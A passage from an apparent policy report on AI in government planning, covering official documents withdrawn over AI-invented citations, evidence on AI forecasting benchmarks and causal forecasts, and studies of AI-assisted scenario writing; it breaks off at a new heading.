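South Africa's case had the largest consequences for a policy. The communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. Journalists at News24 found that at least six of its 67 references did not exist. Some named journals that do not exist, and others named real journals that had never published the articles. The department withdrew the draft 16 days after publishing it. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated references without checking them, and he promised consequences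 for those responsible. He called the episode "a major embarrassment", according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

Nomalanga Mashinini, a lecturer in cyber law, argues on allAfrica that the department's failure to explain what happened matters more than the embarrassment. It has not said which tool its staff used, at what stage, or which parts of the policy relied on the false sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether the errors affected only the reference list or also the policy's priorities. Some of the false references also named respected scholars, making them appear to endorse things they never wrote.

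In the most recent case, the US Department of Health and Human Services changed its rules in June 2026 for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring programmes to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. The department cited sources for the idea in seven footnotes. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations that sued, looked up each source. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), she found that two of the articles did not exist and that three others had never appeared in the journals named. Those three were attributed to real authors who had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, but those articles did not support the department's claims.

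The judge, Christopher Cooper, wrote that such references were "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this, as the department had not admitted using AI. On 19 August, his *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked the new policy until a final ruling. He found that the department had probably acted unreasonably, because several requirements were too vague to follow and it had not properly explained the change. The footnotes were only a small part of the reason for his decision. He did not restore the grants the department had already ended, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams.

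Crosscheck notes that the false references appeared in a programme that must by law spend most of its money on methods that rigorous studies have shown to work. The department itself had noted that hardly any standards for teaching body literacy existed. If officials ask a language model for evidence in such a case, the studies they need may not exist, and the model may invent them. That risk is high for diffuse problems, where planners often need evidence on questions that nobody has studied.

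### Why checking failed

An invented reference often combines a real author, a real journal and a plausible title, so even a reader who knows the field may recognise the name and trust the reference. Expert reviewers usually read a draft's argument and assume that the writer has consulted the sources. Before language models, this assumption was mostly safe, because inventing a convincing reference took some effort and an intent to deceive.

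Spot checks can easily miss errors when most references are right. About one in 19 footnotes in the ENISA report was wrong. A reviewer who checked ten at random would have had a 58% chance of finding no errors, and would have needed to check more than 50 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Checking every reference is practical, however. At five minutes each, all 492 footnotes would take 41 hours, and South Africa's 67 references would take less than six.

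Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking the sources. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law whom iAfrica quotes, blames ENISA's process, which had no compulsory step for verifying them. A government that hires consultants can easily assume they have checked the references, while the consultants may assume the government is mainly interested in the recommendations.

In all six cases, people outside the organisation (journalists, academics and an opposing lawyer) found the errors, which they could do because the documents were public. Most advice to ministers is confidential, so only a few busy readers would have a chance to spot an invented study in a private briefing. The six cases are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

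### What rules would catch

Fourie and colleagues propose five principles for using language models in policymaking: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency (CRAFT). Rigour bears most directly on invented sources, because it requires policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified until they have compared it with the original sources. Anyone who followed this rule would have discovered that an invented article did not exist when they tried to open it.

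The other principles would have helped less directly. Accountability gives a named person a reason to insist on the check before publication. Control means that an organisation decides what to use a model for and stays able to do the work without it, so an agency could have barred models from supplying references. Fairness requires officials to look for groups and views that a model has left out, which would not have exposed a false footnote but would be useful when a tool shortens a list of themes.

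Fourie and colleagues say that transparency means stating where and how people used a model, with more detail when it affected the substance than when it only improved the wording. They follow this rule in their own paper, disclosing that a language model helped them gather and combine source material, criticised parts of the paper and drafted a table. They also say that they verified every factual claim. Readers can learn from this disclosure what to be careful about, but not how well the claims were checked.

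Canada's new clause has the same limit. Bidders disclose how they intend to use AI, but an employee may turn to a chatbot at the last minute without telling anyone. If the government knows that a bidder will use AI for research, it can ask for copies of the sources or hold back part of the fee until someone has checked them. It can also assess AI-related risks before or after it awards a contract. The clause would not have applied to the American grant rules, or to the South African policy if officials wrote it themselves.

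Requiring authors to supply a working link or a copy of every source would catch most invented references, whether or not they disclosed using AI. Software can do much of the checking by searching library catalogues for each title. Checking that a real article supports the sentence citing it is harder. A language model could do a first check, but RAND's results are a reason not to rely on it alone. One of the articles behind the "body literacy" footnotes was a real study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. The department had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex, and a catalogue search would not have revealed the mismatch.

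## Can AI forecast what will happen, and what a policy would change?

Planners can judge a forecasting system only by its record on earlier questions. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. That record is a weaker guide to how well they would do on policy questions, which are about what a decision would change and often take years to resolve.

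### How an AI forecasting system works

A typical forecasting system runs one or more language models through a series of research steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the system built by Cassi AI, which led the institute's rankings at the time. The system first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. It then collects recent material and drops whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models each make a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

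The earlier question was whether the invented region will have fewer than 40,000 call-centre and clerical workers at the end of 2029. Its sub-questions might cover how quickly such jobs have disappeared elsewhere and which contracts local employers could lose. If three models gave probabilities of 30%, 35% and 70%, a simple rule would be to use the middle figure, 35%. A model given their reasoning might also detect that the 70% depended on a closure that the employer had since cancelled.

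The blogger Scott Alexander tried one of these systems for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026. He asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, how likely the US rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. Its system produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost him $8. The reasons listed included the number of viruses that cause colds and the lack of any routine national count of infections. A forecast from the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times.

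Speed also lets a system do research that a person would skip. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, writes in Telling the Future that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer a single question. Developers can also give a system only the information available on some past date, compare its forecast with what happened, change the instructions and repeat the test, which wouldn't work with a person who already knew the outcome.

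### Scores and baselines

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a system gave a probability of 0.9 to an event that happened, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that did not. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average, 0.18, is the score. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring gives large mistakes more weight, so the 0.7 forecast accounts for about nine tenths of the total here.

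A score of 0.18 should be judged against a baseline, the simple method a tool must beat before its result counts as skill. Someone who knew only that a third of such events happen, and so gave each one a 33% chance, would have scored 0.22. The system's three forecasts were slightly better.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used the same kind of baseline to test language models on questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract therefore works as a probability. The models saw only the question and could not search. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the baseline, and a small Qwen model did worse than the baseline. None of these models is current, but the test suggests that much of a modern system's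 skill may come from the research it does.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training text, as the institute explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Half of the questions in each round come from templates applied to public data, such as share prices or records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often call for judgement about one-off events.

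In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Its test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would fairly often produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Such a test can miss a small difference, so the results are consistent with parity but don't prove it.

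Two months later an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. Others took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Earlier that summer Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning at 15%. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and de Neufville, writing while the contest was under way, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches.

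*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI systems. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI team's probability for what happened divided by the human team's, averaged over the questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20.03, roughly as if it had given a 41% chance to outcomes that the human team gave 50%. It scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer score corresponds to 49.9% against 50%, a difference well within the range of chance.

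Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Adding more systems to the team made its forecasts worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08. A planning office that buys forecasts from several suppliers should therefore check each supplier's record before averaging the forecasts.

### Old human scores and market prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is easy to verify. The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, where people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and a large randomised trial found that teams did better than individuals.

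The human sample is also small. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts 39 superforecasters, who answered 57 market questions that have since resolved. People and AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty, but it warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Wilson's figures avoid this problem because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

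Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, almost exactly tracked the prices it received. Dominus therefore compared 527 entrants with the market. Of these, 442 did clearly worse. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the correction, a few of so many entrants would have appeared to beat the market by luck.

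The benchmark compares entrants with the price on the day of the deadline, which was somewhat more accurate than the older price they received. An entrant could therefore improve on the price it had and still fail the test. Even so, three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

The institute also ran its own simple models with and without the market price. On a scale where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Few people trade contracts on diffuse problems such as clerical employment in one region, so a planner's system would have to do without the input that helped these models most. The best systems do far more research than these simple models, so their scores would presumably drop less without a market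 price.

Some developers have made money by betting against market prices, which is evidence that their systems can do more than copy those prices. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch had earned 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000. But the successful bettors are the ones people hear about. A bettor can also choose among hundreds of markets and act only where the price looks wrong, while a government has to answer the questions that its problem raises.

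Contests can also reward a lucky guess over a sound forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with two biased coins, one that lands heads two thirds of the time and one that lands heads one third of the time. Someone secretly picks one and tosses it many times. A forecaster who does not know which coin it is should say 50% for every toss, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Always saying 67% scores about 0.22 with the first coin and 0.33 with the second, which is worse on average. But if one rival always says 67% and another always says 33%, one of them will almost certainly beat the forecaster who says 50%. Real contests can resemble this when many questions depend on the same unknown event, such as whether a war spreads.

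Good Judgment also objects to the questions, which include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The company would prefer questions that real decision-makers had asked. Governments are beginning to ask such questions, and Mantic, a British start-up, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. De Neufville points out that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely.

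### Conditional and causal forecasts

Conditional forecasts, such as the risk of high unemployment in a region with and without a retraining scheme, are a step towards predicting what a policy would change. But only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the region will either launch the scheme or not.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems apparently did not fully understand what a condition was. The only account of this test seems to be a November 2026 post by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures. The institute's researchers told him that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on such questions and that they expected it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

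Even perfect conditional forecasts could mislead a minister. The earlier example of a government that launches a scheme when automation is fast showed this for one region, and the same problem exists in data from many regions. In the invented case below, "hard hit" means that a region is losing clerical jobs quickly.

| Regions | Share that are hard hit | Risk of high unemployment if hard hit | Risk elsewhere | Overall risk |
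|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a retraining scheme | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Without a scheme | 10% | 70% | 15% | 20.5% |

The overall risk with a scheme is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. Without one it is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15%, or 20.5%. Regions with schemes have a much higher overall risk, even though the scheme lowers the risk by ten points in hard-hit regions and by five points elsewhere. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because most regions that launch schemes are hard-hit. A perfectly calibrated system given only whether a region had a scheme would forecast 50% for regions with one and 20.5% for regions without.

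To estimate the scheme's effect, an analyst has to compare regions that were hit similarly hard. If half the regions have schemes, 45% of all regions are hard hit. Applying each row's risks to that mix gives an average risk of 32.5% if every region had a scheme (0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 10%) and 39.75% if none did, so the scheme lowers the average risk by about seven points. Planners who already know that their region is hard hit can compare 60% with 70%.

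This correction works because being hard hit is the only relevant difference in the example. If the regions with schemes also had better colleges, the analyst would attribute the colleges' effect to the scheme. Correcting for too much also distorts the estimate. The scheme reduces unemployment by helping clerks find work, so comparing only regions where equal numbers of clerks had found new work would hide most of its effect.

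The institute's researchers suggested to Alexander that a system could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the economy was already weak, produce 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do it for a modest fee. However, choosing the ten conditions requires a theory of what causes unemployment and what leads governments to act, which computing power does not provide.

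Some companies already sell forecasts of this kind. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate tool when the condition is something they control, such as a project's funding. That tool forecasts the outcome of each option and lists the assumptions made about the intervention. This addresses the right question, but Alexander found no studies of how well such methods work.

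### Tests in a strategy game

Researchers can't run a real region both with and without a policy, but they can do this with a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict its later state. To test forecasts of cause and effect, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the computer play on. They can then score forecasts of the change's effect. In two pilots, all nine models showed a small average gain, though the researchers present the pilots as demonstrations, not a full test of causal forecasting.

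Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, carried out a much larger test in the same game, with eleven language models and 475 game worlds. They compared what happened after a real change with what happened after no change. They also asked about placebos, changes too trivial or irrelevant to matter. To grade the predicted size of the effects, they used a measure called capture:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the true effects)

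A perfect forecaster has a capture score of 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose a retraining scheme lowers the risk of high unemployment by 10 points and a model predicts a drop of 30. The error is 20, so capture is 1 − 20/10, or −1, even though the model was right that the scheme helps.

Most of the models in *CivWorldBench* made this sort of mistake. They predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but when they had information about the whole game world, nine of the eleven had a capture score below −0.3, meaning that their estimates of the size of effects were worse than assuming no change. The models also shifted their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes, which suggests that the mention of a change affected their forecasts more than its content did.

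Luck in the game explains only part of this. Chance events make two runs differ, so even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game would have scored only about 0.39, but luck alone cannot push a score below zero. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 with extra tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. Better methods can therefore help, but no one has a comparable manual drawn from hundreds of real regions that have already been through the automation of clerical work.

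The models that were best at ordinary forecasts were not reliably the best at predicting the effects of changes, so a high rank on ForecastBench is a poor reason to choose a model as a policy adviser. However, this evidence comes from a game whose civilisations follow programmed rules, whereas employers and unions may respond to a policy in new ways. Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal forecasts might be similar in both. That is plausible but untested. Companies have also released stronger models since this study.

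Planners could use the same kind of placebo test before trusting an estimate of what the retraining scheme would do. They could ask the same system how unemployment would change if the region renamed its training department, which should have no effect. If the forecast moves by five points, a predicted improvement of seven points from the scheme is very weak evidence that the scheme would help.

### Questions that resolve too late

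A college that the region builds now may still be training people in 2045, but the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill extends the range of useful forecasts, but most plans for diffuse problems run much longer than 300 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that people still forecast better than AI when looking years ahead, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

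AI forecasting tools answer long-range questions even when no one will be able to score the answers for decades. In December 2026, Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* described asking Metaculus's Autocast, which takes almost any question, whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

One substitute for a score is agreement between forecasters. When Alexander asked about respiratory infections in 2040, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, FutureSearch gave 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasters were independent. AI systems draw on many of the same sources and often use the same underlying models, so when they agree about the region in 2040, they may share the same mistake. In the prediction-market test by Li and colleagues, models tended to make large errors on the same questions, and this tendency was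 stronger for recent events than for older ones.

Researchers could also test AI on past events. In Alexander's ideal experiment, they would remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to forecast them. This is difficult because telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not remove that knowledge. At least one study has examined human forecasts that looked 25 years ahead, but it cannot show whether AI would do as well.

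Simulated worlds can reveal weaknesses in forecasting within hours, although a turn in a game does not correspond to any number of months in a real economy. In the Freeciv test by Lee and colleagues, the average error in forecasts of quantities, such as the number of cities, was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as it was 30 turns ahead. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) studied the same kind of forecasts and, according to its title, more capable models do worse "When It Matters Most". At the longest horizons, the model gave civilisations' treasuries only a 10% chance of falling below a given level, but they did so about half the time.

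For the region, the most worrying long-range forecasting record is on AI itself. Alexander writes that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Some experts see these underestimates as a single large error that affected many related questions. Others think that forecasting from past frequencies, which works well on most subjects, fails when technology changes this fast.

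The region's forecasts of job losses, tax revenue and demand for training all depend on the speed of AI progress, so they could be wrong in the same direction. Asking an AI system to assume faster progress does not solve this. The institute's researchers told Alexander that the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out the consequences.

Planners can still break a distant question into nearer ones, such as how many call-centre contracts will lapse by next June, how many clerical jobs employers will advertise this winter, and whether a large local employer will stop hiring within a year. Contests are starting to supply comparable records. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI systems to compete on about 35 questions that will resolve by the end of 2027. Good scores on such questions would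 show that a system can forecast about a year ahead. Planners would still have to decide how closely the next year's contracts and hiring are linked to unemployment in 2040, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2040.

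## Can AI write scenarios that help planners?

Planners who cannot forecast what their region will be like in 2040 can still test their plan against several scenarios and change it where it fails. With AI, writing those scenarios takes almost no effort. It is less clear whether they leave planners better prepared, because researchers have run few tests and most of those did not measure preparedness.

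### How planners build a set of scenarios

The best-known example of scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how Shell's planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that ranged from steady growth without a crisis to producer states restricting the oil supply. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption.

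A common way to write scenarios is to list the forces that could shape the future, pick the two most uncertain, and combine two possible outcomes for each to get four futures. In the invented region, the two forces could be how fast employers automate clerical work and whether other local employers are hiring. Suppose the region plans to double the places at its training colleges by 2029.

| | Other employers are hiring | Few employers are hiring |
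|---|---|---|
| Fast automation | The new places fill and most trainees find work | Clerks retrain but stay unemployed |
| Slow automation | Many clerks change jobs without retraining, and classrooms stand half empty | Clerks hold on to their jobs and few enrol |

The plan works well in only one of the four futures. The region might therefore rent classrooms instead of building them, and keep some money for business grants until it sees whether employers are hiring. It can make both changes without knowing how likely each future is.

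Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual standards for a good set of scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects. The scenarios should also differ in structure, rather than being variations on one theme. A plausible scenario is one that could happen, even if it is unlikely.

Planners normally write scenarios in workshops, which produce three to five stories and cover only the factors that participants have time to consider. Few organisations have the resources to repeat the exercise whenever conditions change. Experts also tend to imagine familiar futures, and the evidence on whether scenario planning corrects this is mixed.

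### The OECD's instant scenarios

*AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2023) made an early case for using ChatGPT. The paper observed that ChatGPT could produce scenarios on almost any topic at essentially no cost, but argued that their usefulness depended on the user's skill in getting good "raw material" out of it. Spaniol and Rowland expected such tools to provide a base for scenarios but thought they were unlikely to replace the people who write them.

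A few months later, two OECD staff members who had strategy meetings coming up and little time to prepare turned this idea into a recipe. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* begins with work that people do themselves. They decide what the exercise is for, then map their own organisation, the players it deals with directly and the wider forces it cannot control. For the region, the players would include employers, unions and national ministries, and the wider forces would include the price of software and the next election. The user then gives a language model seven prompts:

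1. Study this background.
2. List the organisation's most important objectives, which tests whether the model has understood the background.
3. List changes among the direct players that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List the most surprising and important changes in politics, the economy, technology, society or the environment that could do the same.
5. Combine these elements into four contrasting stories, each with a catchy name, and describe how each affects the objectives.
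6. For each story, write two questions that the organisation should ask itself now.
7. Put everything in a table, with the opportunities, threats and changes of activity that each story implies.

After each answer, the user corrects mistakes and can add forecasts or early signs of change that the model missed. The fifth prompt calls for contrasting stories but does not name the two drivers, so the region's planners could get four stories that all feature fast automation. A planner who wants the four futures in the table above has to specify them.

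The guide's warnings are unusually frank. It calls the method experimental and unproven, and recommends it only to people who already know how to build scenarios, because "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". The results may be good enough for an informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for an official publication without a thorough review. The guide advises users to disclose the AI's part and check for invented facts and prejudice. It adds that they may prefer to write the scenarios themselves when the exercise is meant to make people think. Its warning that the tools do no research is out of date, since AI agents now search for sources.

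UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a similar method from Australia, in which the model can also criticise and revise its own scenarios. Managers then check whether the scenarios cover enough uncertainty, and adjust their time horizon, complexity and tone. The researchers developed the method over seven runs of an executive MBA course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. This experience suggests that managers can use the method, but not that it produces better scenarios than they would have written alone.

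Many professionals already use AI without waiting for such evidence. In a 2025 survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, 63% used it to develop scenarios, according to UNSW Business School. 93% of private-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in this work, compared with 53% in the public sector.

### Tests with people

*Co-Creating the Future with AI* (Persson, Amann and colleagues) describes a day-long workshop on the future of recycling in the Swedish city of Borås. Ten managers from the municipal energy and environmental company worked from a grid of seven themes instead of two drivers. Each theme had two or three possible directions, such as cheap, volatile or expensive energy, giving 288 combinations. Two groups each chose one direction per theme. A facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT 3.5 while the managers listened to a presentation, and the groups then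 discussed the draft scenarios.

ChatGPT's drafts mostly restated the lists of choices as paragraphs. They did start one useful argument, because they described some trends as progress when managers thought those trends were harmful.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that making a scenario had given them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value, but were closer to neutral on whether the method was clear. Half thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best. Persson and colleagues read this as a sign that people were not biased towards their own work, but with four scenarios, people choosing at random would pick their own about a quarter of the time, so three out of six is no evidence against a bias. No group worked without AI, so one cannot tell from the workshop how much ChatGPT contributed. The researchers say the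 workshop could be considered a pilot.

A much larger experiment had a proper comparison group but didn't involve scenarios. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* studied "strategic foresight", its term for the ability to predict how a strategy will turn out. The 348 participants had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched two crowdfunding pitches, one for a water-filter bottle and one for a device that charges and stores gadgets at a power socket. They listed the pros and cons of each and chose the start-up they expected to do better. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and limited some to three minutes per pitch.

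| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of factor listed, no time limit (maximum 20) | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Kinds of factor listed, time limit | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Chose the successful start-up, no time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Chose the successful start-up, time limit | 54% | 65% |

The chatbot clearly broadened what people considered, though its users listed fewer points of each kind. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With the two time conditions combined, 65% of chatbot users and 58% of the others chose correctly, a gap of about 8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10. The chatbot could therefore have slightly reduced accuracy or improved it considerably. Everyone judged the same two start-ups, so the experiment tested a single prediction many times.

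Chatbot users reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their lists. A planning team could have the same trouble with a tool that returns forty scenarios, since someone still has to decide which ones matter.

In a small classroom trial, Coppoletta, Bechthold and Filice had 18 students in six teams try a scenario process with three AI tools on the same case, and compared the tools qualitatively.

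No published study seems to have had judges blindly compare complete scenarios written by AI and by people. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) came closest, but it used lists of risks rather than complete scenarios. It covered four AI products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that arranges assisted dying. For each product, six copies of the language model GPT-4.1 mini listed the immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and then the wider effects on society. Eighty-four people did the same exercise, some with AI help.

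The researchers then had 170 experts rate the AI's risks and 120 others rate the people's, without telling them where the risks came from. The experts judged 93% of the AI's risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. For people working without AI, the share was between 12% and 43% in most cases, but 100% for experts considering the assisted-dying app. The AI's risks were rated more novel than the people's, but less likely and less severe.

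Because different experts rated the two lists, some of these gaps may come from differences between the raters. Only seven senior specialists rated both, and they considered about 75% of the AI's risks systemic. The clearest gain was in the number of risks. Experts working alone listed 7–17 per product, while those who could ask AI for help listed 23–32. This supports Spaniol and Rowland's view of AI as a source of raw material, but a planner still has to turn a list of risks into a few distinct stories.

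### Sameness and familiar futures

Language models learn common patterns in text, so they may describe much the same future each time. Fröhling and colleagues ran their system 30 times for each product. The risks fell into six categories, including political, economic and environmental, in nearly the same proportions on each run, with an average similarity above 0.95. The individual risks could differ, but new ones became rare after about 20 runs. Environmental effects were almost absent from every run, so a planner could not have filled that gap by running the system again.

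AI-generated stories can share a plot as well as a subject. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had the small model gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of them, someone who lives in or returns to a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The stories were short fiction from a one-line prompt, and the model is now old. But a planning tool that repeated this plot would be a poor guide to lost clerical jobs, because most of its scenarios would show towns recovering through community events.

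*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the problem reinforces itself as people absorb the models' typical patterns into their own writing and reasoning. The start-up experiment doesn't show that chatbot users' lists were more varied. Their lists were further from the average list, but the researchers calculated that average over all participants, so the chatbot users' lists could still have been close to one another.

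The complaint that AI favours familiar futures has less evidence behind it. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that models trained on existing text tend to present current social arrangements as the default. The World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* (2025) reports that respondents to the 2025 survey also worried that AI draws on existing knowledge and struggles to look ahead. Persson and colleagues say a model trained on the past might not anticipate an event like Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which changed the supply of energy and materials that recycling depends on.

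The most closely related measurement does not support these arguments. Experts in the study by Fröhling and colleagues rated the AI's risks as more novel than the people's, and one senior specialist said they had never thought of a few of the AI's risks in that way. However, the people's risks were easy to beat on novelty, as they mostly scored between 1 and 2.3 out of 5.

One remedy is to give copies of the model different attitudes. In an early trial without assigned attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the last round were harmful. Fröhling and colleagues then told the six copies to be, for example, "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic", and the results became more varied. Planners can also measure how varied a set of scenarios is before they use it. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (2024) does this for five standard storylines from climate research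 by calculating the distance between each pair. The closest pair is 2.2 apart and the furthest pair is 5.6 apart, so a team with time for only two storylines would learn more from the furthest pair.

Abdelwahed and colleagues use a search program instead of a language model. An analyst writes down the actors, what each one wants, what each can do and when, and the starting situation. The program searches for chains of events up to a chosen length. It rejects those that contradict themselves, contain an action without a motive, do not affect the organisation's concerns, or end as everyone expected. It returns one story for each ending and does not favour likely endings over unlikely ones.

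The researchers tried the program on six countries as of 1 January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or not, which gives 32,768 combinations. With at most five events per story, the program returned eight stories, in which five of the pairs went to war. Those five included all three pairs that did go to war in the next five years. Someone drawing five pairs at random would have had a 2% chance of including all three, but someone who picked the most hostile pairs might have done well too. The researchers wrote their model after the wars had begun, and they offer the case as an illustration, not a test. In a second case, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program's stories included the blockage of 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

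The program cannot include an event in its stories if the analyst left it out. If nobody in the region considers that employers might cut hours instead of jobs, none of the stories will include that possibility.

### Local knowledge

Fröhling and colleagues asked the seven specialists what the AI had missed for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app, and they added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Another thought that griefbots might take over arranging funerals from families and religious communities. The specialists also dismissed some of the AI's risks as too general, such as data breaches, which could happen with any AI product. A specialist's list would presumably have had gaps too, so the 19 additions do not show that AI misses more than a person would.

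Rettberg and Wigers found a related weakness in their AI-generated stories, which were full of national symbols but described countries as an outsider would. They note that the model associates Norwegian fjords with the film *Frozen* rather than with bridges or salmon farms. Similarly, a model writing about a particular region with many call centres could describe a typical one and miss what only the people there know.

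The usual remedy is to give the model the information it lacks. The OECD guide has users add their own knowledge after each answer, and the Borås managers chose from trends they had helped develop. Fröhling and colleagues suggest starting with individual experiences, such as one child's use of a toy, and working up to effects on society. Nobody has yet measured how much these steps help.

### How detail makes a story seem likelier

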